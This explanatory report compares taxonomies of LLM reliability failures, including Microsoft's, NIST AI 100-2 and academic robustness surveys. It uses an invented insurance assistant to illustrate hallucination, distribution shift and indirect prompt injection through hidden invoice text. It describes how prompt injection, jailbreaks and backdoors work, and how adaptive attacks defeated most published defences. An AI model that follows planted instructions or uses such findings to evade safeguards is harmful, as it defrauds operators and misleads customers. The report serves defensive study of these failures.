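# Robustness threat taxonomies for large language models: how they classify reliability failures and assign controls

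## What a threat taxonomy is and which failures it has to sort

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways a system can fail or be harmed. Organisations use one to decide what to test before they release a system and what to protect once people depend on it. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and they fail in ways that older software does not. They state falsehoods fluently, follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a file, and give answers that are out of date. Standards bodies, companies, security groups and academic researchers have published lists of such failures, but they often classify the same failure differently.

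Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, an early list of failures and a joint document of Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, mainly to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. When they tried their framework on teams inside Microsoft and on 23 outside partners, they found that developers and lawyers kept translating machine-learning failures into familiar software attacks such as data theft. Microsoft then changed its company-wide procedure for building secure software and gave its incident responders a scale for rating the severity of each new kind of vulnerability.

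Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a later list as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Threat modelling means working out in advance how a particular system could go wrong. For each class on the list, the system's builders ask whether the failure can occur there, under what conditions, and whether any existing safeguard would detect or prevent it.

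### An insurance assistant and three failures

An invented example, an insurer's chat assistant for customers, illustrates the definitions. Its developers fine-tuned a general-purpose language model (trained it further) on past answers by service staff and wrote standing instructions for it. When a customer asks a question, the software searches a store of policy documents and puts the matching passages into the model's input, along with the question and any file the customer has uploaded. The model writes a reply. It can also mark a claim as checked and pass it on for payment.

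In failure A, a customer asks what she gets back if she cancels in the seventh week. The passages in the model's input cover cancellation within 14 days but not later. The assistant replies that anyone who cancels within 60 days gets a full refund of the premium. The insurer has no such rule. Nobody has tampered with the system, and the policy terms are the same as when the developers tested it.

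In failure B, a customer uploads a repair invoice to support a claim. The file contains a line of white text on a white background, invisible to a person, that tells the assistant to treat the claim as already checked. The assistant marks the claim as checked and passes it on for payment. Someone, perhaps the customer or the repair shop, put the line there on purpose.

Failure C begins on 1 January, when the insurer raises the water-damage excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) from €250 to €500. Nobody replaces the old wording in the document store or fine-tunes the model again. In February a customer asks about the excess and the assistant answers €250, which was correct in December.

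### Threat, vulnerability, failure, harm and control

Failure B illustrates each term. The threat is the possibility that somebody plants an instruction in an uploaded file. The vulnerability is the model's weakness at telling instructions apart from material it should only read. The failure is the assistant marking an unchecked claim as checked. The harm is the money the insurer then pays on a false claim. A control is a safeguard, such as a rule that a clerk looks at every claim above €1,000 before payment.

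The standard definitions of "threat" and "vulnerability" cover more than attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of definitions from its own and related publications. Most definitions in the entry *threat* mention unauthorised access, disclosure, denial of service or the like, but the broadest covers "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact organizational operations". The entry *vulnerability* describes a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and the entry *threat source* includes situations that may trigger one by accident. Under the entry *threat event*, an event need only have the potential to cause undesirable consequences. By these definitions, a change in policy terms can be a threat just as a doctored invoice can, so limiting a taxonomy to attacks is a choice rather than a requirement.

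The word "control" also has a range of meanings. NIST's entry *security control* ties it to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, meaning that only the right people can read or change it and that they can get it when they need it. NIST's entry *C-SCRM control*, which concerns supply-chain risk, covers safeguards that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The second sense suits language models better. For example, software that compares every statement about refunds with the policy text lowers the chance of failure A, even though nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any information.

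Controls can be technical, like that comparison, or organisational, like the clerk. A protocol is a set procedure for testing for, monitoring or responding to a class of failure. The insurer might guard against failure C by rerunning 200 test questions, with freshly written answers, whenever the terms change.

### Robustness and reliability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. They define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts both definitions. It is a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. The chapter discusses robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable", where it says that robustness and accuracy both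 contribute to a system's trustworthiness but can conflict. It covers adversarial examples under a separate heading, "Secure and Resilient".

Researchers disagree on whether robustness includes reliability or is part of it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines robustness narrowly, as preserving correct behaviour under small or otherwise admissible changes to a model's input. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) includes reliability, factuality, safety and fairness in robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety.

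Much of this comes from the papers' different starting points. Maloyan builds on research into attacks on neural networks, where the natural test is to alter an input and see whether the output changes. Kumar and Mishra start from the trust that people place in a deployed system, and it makes little difference to someone who has received a false answer whether a changed input produced it. They also name the lack of standard definitions as an obstacle to comparing studies. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, where reliability was already the umbrella term.

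Rabanser and colleagues' robustness measure shows what is lost when the two ideas merge. To test robustness to wording, they run a set of tasks, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and run the tasks again. The score is the second accuracy divided by the first, capped at 1. If the insurance assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 72 after rewording, it scores 0.9. A worse assistant that answers 40 correctly both times scores 1. The measure also would not penalize an assistant for inventing the 60-day refund rule under every wording, even though customers could not rely on that assistant.

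Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or circumstances change, by accident or by design. A reliability failure is any case in which the system does not do what people rely on it to do, whether or not anyone attacked it. Failures A, B and C are all reliability failures, but only B and C are robustness failures in the strict sense, because in A neither the inputs nor the circumstances had changed.

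Failures like A matter in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which reports on the same project, says that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models tested on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The researchers found this by examining full transcripts of the agents' work, because accuracy scores alone would not have revealed it.

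### Hallucination

Hallucination, which NIST prefers to call confabulation, is fluent output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. An answer can have one of these faults without the other.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Russinovich, Salem and colleagues) does not name this distinction, but its medical examples fall on both sides of it. A model that recommends insulin for severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) makes a false claim, whatever text it was given. Another model summarises instructions for treating bacterial meningitis and includes the antibiotic but omits the steroid that should accompany it. A reader can find this error by comparing the summary with the original. The article also keeps a citation that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied, with a note that no paper by the cited author supports the statement.

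The answer in failure A fails both tests, because the insurer has no 60-day rule and the supplied passages don't mention one. If those passages had set a 30-day limit, the answer would also have contradicted them. In failure C, the answer of €250 matches the supplied text but is false, because the document store still holds the old wording. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as when the assistant names the correct ombudsman for complaints but no passage mentions one.

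This affects which controls can work. Software can compare a reply with the supplied text using only the input and output, so an insurer can run that check on every message. The check would probably catch failure A, but it would miss failure C. Checking a reply against the world requires an outside source that somebody has to keep up to date.

Russinovich and colleagues trace hallucination to how the models work. A model usually draws each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a probability distribution, so it may recall a fact correctly 99 times in 100 and miss it once. It also builds on what it has already written, so if an answer starts wrongly, the model may go on to justify the error. For example, an assistant that has written "within 60 days" can then explain how to claim the money.

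### Adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An adversarial input is an input crafted to make the model misbehave. The classic formal version starts with an ordinary input *x* and a measure of distance *d*. An attacker may replace *x* with any input *x′* for which *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where ε is a small limit on the change. The attack succeeds if the model handles *x* correctly and *x′* wrongly.

For text, whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on the choice of *d*. Maloyan sets out three common options. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so it also covers typing errors and added words. Semantic distance converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the two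 lists. "Cancel my policy" and "I'd like to end my cover" are far apart by Levenshtein distance but close by semantic distance. A model can therefore be robust under one measure but not another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies both *d* and ε.

Prompt injection falls outside this definition. It is an adversarial input containing instructions that override those of the developer or the user, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document or web page that the model reads, as in failure B. Maloyan notes that the change need not be small, because the attack exploits the model's ability to follow instructions. Maloyan gives typical limits of 1 to 10 edits for Levenshtein distance, which a hidden 25-word sentence in an invoice far exceeds.

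Raising ε to 30 would not fix the definition. The perturbation definition assumes that a small change leaves the correct answer the same, but 30 edits could also change the invoice's amount, date and repair shop name, and then the assistant *should* respond differently. For an injected instruction, the test should be whether the text has any authority to direct the assistant, rather than how large the change is. Text in an invoice has no such authority.

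Russinovich and colleagues also trace the problem to current models' failure to rigorously separate the channel for instructions from the channel for data. They add that indirect injection can happen without malice, which complicates any taxonomy built around attackers. In their example, a company gives a customer-service model an internal price list, a purchase history and a customer's email, and asks it to draft a reply offering a discount. The model takes something in this material as an implicit instruction and sends the customer the entire list of internal discounts. The mechanism is the same as in failure B.

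They treat jailbreaks, prompts that a user writes to get a model past its safeguards, as a separate risk. Jailbreaks are also adversarial inputs, but their instructions come directly from the user, whereas in failure B the instruction comes through a file that the assistant was only supposed to read.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. If *x* is a question and *y* its correct answer, the joint distribution p(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of that question and answer occurring together, and under shift it differs between training and deployment. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare this with the adversarial case, in which someone adds a disturbance δ to the input, changing (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + δ, *y*)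 while the correct answer stays the same.

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*)

The factor p(*x*) is how often each question comes up, and p(*y* | *x*) is which answer is correct for a given question. In covariate shift, p(*x*) changes while p(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, after a storm most customers ask about flooded cellars, which were rare in the test questions, but the correct answers haven't changed. In concept shift, p(*y* | *x*) changes. Failure C is a concept shift because customers ask about the excess just as they did before, but the correct answer has changed from €250 to €500.

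Covariate shift and concept shift call for different remedies. Under covariate shift the old examples remain true, and the developers need more examples of the unfamiliar kind. Under concept shift some of the old examples have become false, and the better the model has learned them, the more reliably it gives the wrong answer. Monitoring incoming questions can detect a surge about cellars, but it would miss failure C, because the questions look the same in February as in December. To detect that failure, the insurer has to track changes to its own terms.

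Failure C also shows that the three names overlap. Russinovich and colleagues list changing facts and a model's training cut-off among the causes of hallucination, so by their account an outdated answer is a hallucination. Kumar and Mishra observe that unfamiliar inputs make hallucination more likely. The overlap is hard to avoid because "hallucination" describes an output, "adversarial input" describes where an input came from, and "distribution shift" describes a relation between two bodies of data. One event can fit two of these names, so a taxonomy's designer has to decide which takes precedence.

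### Five questions for sorting failures

That decision depends on the question by which a taxonomy sorts. Five are in common use, and for the insurance assistant they give these answers:

| Question | A: invented refund rule | B: hidden instruction | C: outdated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend it? | No | Yes, whoever wrote the hidden line | No |
| Where in the system does it arise? | In the model as it writes, after the search returned no relevant passage | Where the uploaded file enters the model's input | In the document store and the fine-tuned model |
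| When in the life cycle? | In use, though the tendency dates from training | In use | After release, when nobody carries the new terms over |
| What caused it? | The model filled a gap with plausible text | The model took data for an instruction | The correct answer changed and the system did not |
| What does it harm? | The customer who relies on the rule, or the insurer if it honours it | The insurer's money and the integrity of its claims records | The customer who expects to pay €250 |

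Published schemes often mix these questions. Kumar and Mishra, for example, combine place, time and cause by grouping the sources of weak robustness under data, model, training and inference (when the model produces an answer).

Which question is most useful depends on the task. Intention matters a great deal after failure B, because the insurer may want to report a fraud. It matters much less for prevention, because separating uploaded text from instructions helps against both a planted line and the accidental disclosure of a price list. An engineer choosing controls will mostly want to know where a failure arises and what caused it, while a risk manager deciding which failures to deal with first needs to know what they harm.

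### The split of 2019

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed 17 kinds of failure and sorted them by intention. Eleven are intentional, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six are unintentional, in which the system itself produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Other authors had already catalogued each group separately, and they wanted to bring both together.

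The document lists the perturbation attack first among the intentional failures. In one example, somebody adds noise to an X-ray image, which changes the model's reading from normal to abnormal. For each intentional failure, the document records whether the attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether it breaks the traditional rules of access. The first seven attacks don't break these rules. The attacker only sends the system an input or contaminates its training data, which helps to explain why ordinary access controls are a poor defence. Failure B broke no access rules either, because the customer was allowed to upload an invoice.

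Distribution shift is number 14, among the unintentional failures. The example is an experiment in which two agents learned in a simulation to reach a goal without touching lava, but failed to avoid the lava when the researchers moved it slightly. Failure C fits this entry. It also fits the phrase "formally correct", because the stored documents support €250. Failure A has no entry. The list dates from 2019, before chatbots built on language models came into wide use, and it does not include hallucination.

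Sorting by intention also separates failures that affect the model in similar ways. Noise that an attacker adds to an image falls under number 1, while noise from fog or poor lighting falls under number 16, "common corruption", although the same training might help against both. Ganesh Pai (2019) raised a different objection in *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers a month after publication. He pointed out that some entries are failures of the software, while others are failures of the process that produced it and can cause the software failures. The last entry, incomplete testing, is clearly a process failure. If an insurer never tests its assistant on the new terms, failure C can result.

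The two halves of the list later had separate successors. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts that in 2020 the company worked with the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 others to codify the security failures alone, in a matrix that has since become MITRE ATLAS. The 2025 taxonomy, which covers AI agents, brought safety and security together again but distinguished them by their consequences. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure often harms users or society at large. The taxonomy now includes hallucination, as an existing failure that matters more in agents because of its likelihood or impact.

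## The NIST taxonomy of attacks, which leaves out accidental failure

NIST AI 100-2 is a more detailed counterpart to the security half of the 2019 list. It catalogues attacks on machine learning and safeguards against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, published in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version. The draft concentrates on AI agents and adds an index of attacks on them, but it sorts attacks by the same criteria as the 2025 edition.

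### Five sorting criteria

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge.

The system type is either predictive or generative. A predictive system assigns its input a label or a number, as a spam filter does, while a generative system produces text, images or other content. The insurance assistant is generative. If the insurer also used a model to score claims for likely fraud, attacks on that model would belong to the predictive branch.

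The stage of an attack is either training or deployment. During training, an attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training data or with the model itself. During deployment, the attacker can usually influence the model only through its input.

The generative branch lists four main attacker capabilities. Training data control lets an attacker insert or change training examples. Model control lets them change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Query access lets them send the model messages, as any customer can. Resource control lets them change documents or web pages that the model will read.

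An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system would fare in the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which account for the safeguards in place.

If the repair shop wrote the hidden line in failure B, this is an attack on a generative system during deployment. Its goal is to violate integrity through resource control. It is a black-box attack because the shop knows only that the insurer uses a model.

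### The attacker's goal as the top level

The taxonomy classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal, and its branch for generative AI has four goals. An availability attack disrupts other people's access to the system, for example through planted text that makes the assistant do a long task before it answers. An integrity attack forces the system to malfunction and produce output that serves the attacker, as in failure B. In a privacy attack, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data, details of the model or the contents of documents the model can read. Security specialists often call this a breach of confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy".

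The fourth goal, misuse, appears only in the generative branch. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, such as those meant to stop it from producing harmful material. Jailbreaks usually serve this goal.

The index of attacks has four headings for the attacker's goal, or what a failure harms, and a fifth, supply chain, for where a failure arises. A developer who builds on someone else's model may inherit a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave as an attacker chose. Researchers have found backdoors that survive further training. An attacker could use a backdoor for any of the four goals.

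Vassilev and colleagues use "goal" to mean the property of the system that the attacker seeks to violate, whatever the motive. A repair shop seeking money and a prankster acting out of curiosity would both be attacking integrity. This makes classification easier, because the insurer can usually see what went wrong with a claim but may never learn why somebody interfered with it.

Sorting attacks by goal also helps with planning, because techniques change quickly while the properties an owner wants to protect stay much the same. The insurer can estimate what a wrongly approved claim would cost without knowing how next year's attackers will get one approved. An engineer who wants to know how an attack enters the system has to look instead at the capability the attack requires.

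### One attack under four headings

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk about the new edition, expected the index to help companies build products that check compliance, as well as making it easier to refer to particular attacks and safeguards. Several attacks appear in the generative half more than once:

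| Attack | Identifier | Headings in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Integrity, privacy |

Giving a technique a single identifier lets a researcher's test, an incident report and a safeguard all refer to prompt injection as NISTAML.018, whatever the attacker's goal. A strict tree would have to place prompt injection under one of its four goals and hide the other three, or split it into four attacks and repeat the same safeguards under each. The index does, however, split model poisoning, which has separate identifiers under availability, integrity and supply chain.

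The generative AI half of the NIST taxonomy's index has 20 entries but only 13 different identifiers. Two more identifiers, for attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection, appear in the text but not in the index. A diagram places indirect injection under misuse, but the index does not. NIST's publication record for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on the first page of the index since June 2025.

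Incident counts have the same problem. Suppose the insurer records 12 prompt injections in a year. Five aim only to get a claim approved, four aim only to read other customers' data, and three aim to do both. A count by identifier gives 12, but a count by goal gives eight under integrity and seven under privacy, or 15 in all.

Assigning risks is harder still. A risk manager who keeps a register by goal could have four rows for prompt injection. The severity differs by row, because a leak of customer data and a single false claim cost different amounts. But the likelihoods are linked, since every row depends on the same weakness in the model. If the rows belong to different departments, each may buy its own safeguard or assume that another has one. The insurer could avoid this by recording both the identifier and the goal, for example "015 under integrity", and making one team responsible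 for all of 015.

### Where the three example failures fall

Failure B has a class, but which one depends on who wrote the hidden line. This report has so far called B an indirect injection because the instruction arrives in a document. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and uses query access, while in an indirect injection the attacker is a third party who uses resource control. B is therefore NISTAML.015 if the repair shop planted the line, but it fits NISTAML.018 better if the customer planted it in her own upload. The file and the model's mistake are identical in both cases, so the insurer may have to investigate the fraud before it can classify the failure.

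The taxonomy has no class for failures A and C. The report's executive summary says that flaws in design and implementation can cause "failures outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", and places them out of scope. It also leaves attacks on the computers and networks around a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. In the talk, Vassilev divided AI risks into adversarial ones, which belong in this taxonomy, and inherent ones, including errors and hallucinations, which other standards address. The only other standard on his slide deals with secure software development, which fits implementation flaws better than it fits an invented refund rule. NIST covers confabulation in a separate profile for generative AI.

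The taxonomy excludes A and C because three of its five sorting criteria describe an attacker, and neither case has one. The insurer only forgot to replace its old wording. If a dishonest employee had instead changed the stored excess from €500 back to €250, the customer would have received the same false answer, but the taxonomy would cover it as an integrity attack that poisons the documents a model searches.

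The taxonomy includes distribution shift only as something attackers exploit. Some jailbreaks use inputs that the model understands but that differ from those in its safety training, such as requests in a less common language. An honest customer writing in that language might also get an answer that the safety training should have prevented. This reliability failure would have the same cause as the jailbreak, but the taxonomy has no class for it.

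### The entry "misaligned outputs"

The entry "Misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027), listed under integrity in the generative half of the index, looks as if it might cover failure A. AI researchers ordinarily call a model "misaligned" when its behaviour departs from what its developers or users want, and an assistant that invents a refund rule fits that description.

In the text, Vassilev and colleagues limit the entry to integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker uses a malicious document or web page to steer the system's output. Their examples include wrong summaries, answers specified by the attacker and the suppression of particular sources. Failure A involves no such document, so it falls outside the entry.

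A summary that is wrong because of a planted instruction may read just like one that the model got wrong unaided, so attacks and accidental failures are hard to tell apart in practice. If the assistant promises a 60-day refund, the insurer cannot tell from the reply alone whether NISTAML.027 applies. It would need a record of the passages in the model's input. If one of them contained the 60-day rule, or an instruction to state it, the insurer would then have to find out who put it there. If none did, the answer is an ordinary hallucination. An insurer that keeps no such records could easily file its hallucinations under NISTAML.027 because of the category's name, and so report attacks that never happened.

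The entry also overlaps with its neighbours. The taxonomy lists NISTAML.015, a method, alongside NISTAML.027, a result of that method, under integrity. If the repair shop wrote the hidden line, failure B fits both entries.

### Safeguards against prompt attacks

Vassilev and colleagues list safeguards for each class of attack. They arrange those against direct prompting attacks by stage, from training through evaluation to deployment, and note that many also work against indirect injection. The main ones are:

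| Safeguard | Against direct prompting attacks | Against indirect prompt injection | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety training, including practice on attacks | Fine-tuning for a single task; training to rank instructions by how trustworthy their source is | Behaviour that training only makes rarer can still be triggered |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, expert red teaming (attempts to break the system) and rewards for reported flaws | The same methods | Tests may miss what attackers with more time, money or luck will find |
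| Input handling | Tags around the user's text; paraphrasing | Removal of instructions from outside data; marks that set untrusted text apart | Changing the input can be expensive or lower performance |
| Detection | A second model that checks inputs and outputs | The same method | Attackers can target the detector, which may fail on the same inputs as the main model |
| System design | Limits on the data and actions available to the model | Separate models with different permissions; narrow interfaces to outside data | The model itself remains vulnerable |

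Another defence against direct attacks makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and combines the answers. An attack that depends on exact wording may fail on most of the copies, but the model has to run several times and the answers may get worse. Developers can also limit the number of queries or hide the model's probabilities, which makes it harder to search for a working attack but also restricts legitimate uses.

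Some safeguards depend on who the attacker is. The operator of a system can log its use and ban people who attack it. In failure B, a ban would stop a dishonest customer but not a repair shop that has no account with the insurer.

Unlike the rest, system design is based on the assumption that the attack will succeed. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to untrusted text may follow instructions in it. The insurer could let one model read the invoice and pass on only a date, an amount and the name of the repair shop, in fixed fields. A separate program with no access to the invoice would record whether a claim had been checked. The hidden line could still corrupt the amount but could not mark the claim as checked.

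The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not assign standard security controls. NIST's publication record does not link it to any of the control families, the groups of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue.

### Theoretical limits

Modern cryptography often uses methods that are provably secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers adopt most safeguards because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

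Several results suggest that better engineering will not remove the problem entirely. Detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so building a detector instead does not avoid the difficulty. Also, no method can reliably detect inputs from a different distribution than the training data when the two distributions overlap, as they probably would for a doctored invoice that looks like thousands of genuine ones.

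A third result, which applies directly to language models, is that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts can trigger it. Suppose safety training cuts the chance that the assistant wrongly marks a claim as checked from one in a hundred to one in a million on ordinary invoices. The result implies that some input would still trigger the error. That input may be hard to find, however, and Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release because it can make an attack require more effort or skill than most attackers have. They add that organisations may need measures beyond testing where the stakes are high.

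NIST (2026) has since announced a proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what mathematics can prove. The agency presents the result, published in June, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. For the insurer, that would mean continuing to test any safeguard against failure B for as long as the assistant accepts uploads.

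Safeguards also involve trade-offs, since a system built to resist attacks may be less accurate. For example, a strict detector might catch 95 of 100 doctored invoices but block 30 of every 1,000 genuine ones, while a looser detector catches 80 and blocks five of every 1,000. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how much fraud and annoyed customers cost the insurer. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure such properties together when they propose a new safeguard.

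### Defences against attackers who adapt

Vassilev and colleagues warned that new safeguards often look powerful until somebody tries an attack that the designers had not foreseen. Seven months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provided evidence for this by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, objected that developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, or against automated attacks designed without that defence in mind.

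Instead, they used attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks scored each input by how close it came to succeeding and revised it over many rounds. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

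One of the 12 defences was spotlighting, which marks parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. NIST lists it as a safeguard against indirect injection. In a benchmark of AI agents that handle tasks such as messaging, the built-in fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against spotlighting. An adaptive search raised the rate above 95%, and people in the competition produced 265 successful attacks against it. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, to keep the model on its task, performed about as badly.

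These figures do not measure the chance that a single doctored invoice would get through. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort that would take. A repair shop that submits three invoices a year gets little feedback and has few chances to improve its attack. An organised group that could experiment on a copy of the assistant would be much closer to the study's conditions.

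The study also tested each defence in isolation, so it does not show how well several would work together. The defences ranged from extra text in the prompt to special training, and all of them tried to stop the model from misbehaving. The insurer's rule that a clerk checks large claims still works after an attack has fooled the model, so the results are not evidence against it. The results do give reason to distrust a low success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks. To get a realistic figure for failure B, an insurer would have to tell its testers which safeguards it uses and give them time to work around those safeguards.

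## Research surveys that divide robustness into dimensions

Academic surveys of robustness include classes for failures A and C, which the NIST taxonomy of attacks leaves out. These surveys sort published research into dimensions, which are separate ways a model can be robust or fragile. Most dimensions do not require an attacker.

Kumar and Mishra define robustness broadly, as maintaining "consistent performance, reliability, and adherence to intended behaviour" despite variations in a model's inputs, context or underlying data. They include accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness in this definition. More formally, if a model *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), robustness is the degree to which *f*(*x*) stays "stable or correct" when *x* is disturbed or comes from a different distribution than the training data. This wording accepts either property, and a model can be stable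 without being correct.

### Seven dimensions

For each of their seven dimensions, Kumar and Mishra describe what an observer would see go wrong and what would cause it. They call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD).

| Dimension | Appearance | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Wrong classifications, harmful output, bypassed safeguards | Attackers exploit accidental patterns on which the model relies |
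| OOD generalisation | Lower accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, styles or languages | The model learned patterns that hold only in its training data |
| Prompt variation | A different answer after a harmless rewording | Overfitting to the instruction formats seen in training |
| Noisy input | Mistakes after typos, poor grammar or transcription errors | Noise in the training data; distraction by irrelevant text |
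| Consistency and reliability of outputs | Contradictions, changing answers, hallucination | No stable internal representation; fluency at the expense of accuracy |
| Fairness under stress | Accuracy that differs between social groups or countries | Unbalanced training data |
| Task-specific robustness | Errors particular to a task, such as faulty logic | Limits in formal reasoning |

Separating how failures appear from what causes them suits the way an organisation handles them. The insurer's service staff can record what they saw, such as a false refund rule, before an engineer knows why it happened.

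Hallucination shares a dimension with inconsistency, but a model can hallucinate without being inconsistent. Kumar and Mishra review one method that detects hallucinations by generating several answers to the same question and checking for disagreement. It would probably catch an assistant that promises a refund within 30, 45 or 60 days on different attempts, but would miss one that wrongly promises 60 days every time.

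The list also sorts dimensions by different criteria. The first four concern the input, the fifth the output, the sixth the people affected, and the last the task. If a customer misspells "cancellation" and receives an invented rule, the failure belongs under both noisy input and reliability of outputs. Kumar and Mishra accept such overlaps and say the dimensions often interact.

### Sources of weakness and their remedies

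Kumar and Mishra also sort weaknesses by source:

- **Data.** Training examples can contain biases, malicious insertions or misleading patterns. If most of the insurer's past refunds went to customers who attached a receipt, the model might learn that a receipt earns a refund.
- **Training.** Standard training minimises the average error, which rewards such shortcuts as long as they usually work. Fine-tuning can also tie a model too closely to one style of question.
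- **Model.** The architecture has weak points of its own, and compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can make it less robust.
- **Inference.** The method of choosing each token affects consistency, and a search that returns poor passages can leave the model worse off than no search at all.

The surveys arrange remedies by stage of development and use. Before training, developers can address weaknesses in the data by cleaning it or adding more varied examples. During training, they can include adversarial examples or penalise reliance on shortcuts. At inference, they can change the prompt or the way the model chooses tokens, which can compensate for faults in the data or training but does not remove them. Filters and checks on the finished answer work whatever the source of the failure. No stage corresponds to the model's architecture, so the remedies only partly match the sources of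 failure.

Even a well-matched remedy can cover only part of a problem. Kumar and Mishra note that a model trained to withstand swapped synonyms may still fail on paraphrases. One remedy for prompt injection makes the model state which instruction it followed, so that software can discard answers that cite a planted instruction. This might stop failure B. A different remedy fetches evidence after the model has answered and compares the answer with it. This would miss failure C, as would any check against outdated documents.

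### A narrower division

Zhang and colleagues divide the subject into adversarial robustness, OOD robustness and methods of evaluation. Fairness has no heading of its own. Their formal definition adds up three quantities:

*L*(LLM(*X*), *Y*) + α · *L*(LLM(*X′*), *Y′*) + β · *d*

Here *L* measures error. The first term is the model's error on the original inputs *X*, with correct answers *Y*, and the second is its error on the altered inputs *X′*, with correct answers *Y′*. The third, *d*, is the distance between the model's results on the two sets. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count. A robust model keeps the total low even under the worst permitted alteration.

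For OOD inputs, Zhang and colleagues accept either the correct answer or an admission that the model does not know. By this standard, the assistant in failure A should have told the customer that it had no information about cancelling in the seventh week.

They put hallucination under OOD robustness, partly because developers cannot retrain a whole model each time knowledge changes. That reason fits failure C better than failure A, in which nothing had changed. They define their adversarial heading by intentional manipulation but include ordinary spelling mistakes and very long inputs under it, so an insurer that used it to count attacks would also count customers' typing mistakes.

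### Where the three example failures fall

| Failure | Dimension in Kumar and Mishra | Source in Kumar and Mishra | Heading in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Consistency and reliability of outputs | Inference: the search found no relevant passage | OOD robustness, under hallucination |
| B: hidden instruction | Adversarial attacks | Inference: the input exploits the model's readiness to follow instructions | Adversarial robustness, under attacks on the prompt |
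| C: outdated excess | OOD generalisation, and also reliability of outputs | Inference: the search found old wording; training: the model learned old answers | OOD robustness, under hallucination |

Kumar and Mishra include concept shift under OOD generalisation, where they attribute failures to the model's reliance on accidental patterns. Failure C appears to fit this dimension but has a different cause. The assistant correctly repeated what was in the document store, so replacing the document would have helped, but training the assistant to ignore accidental patterns would not.

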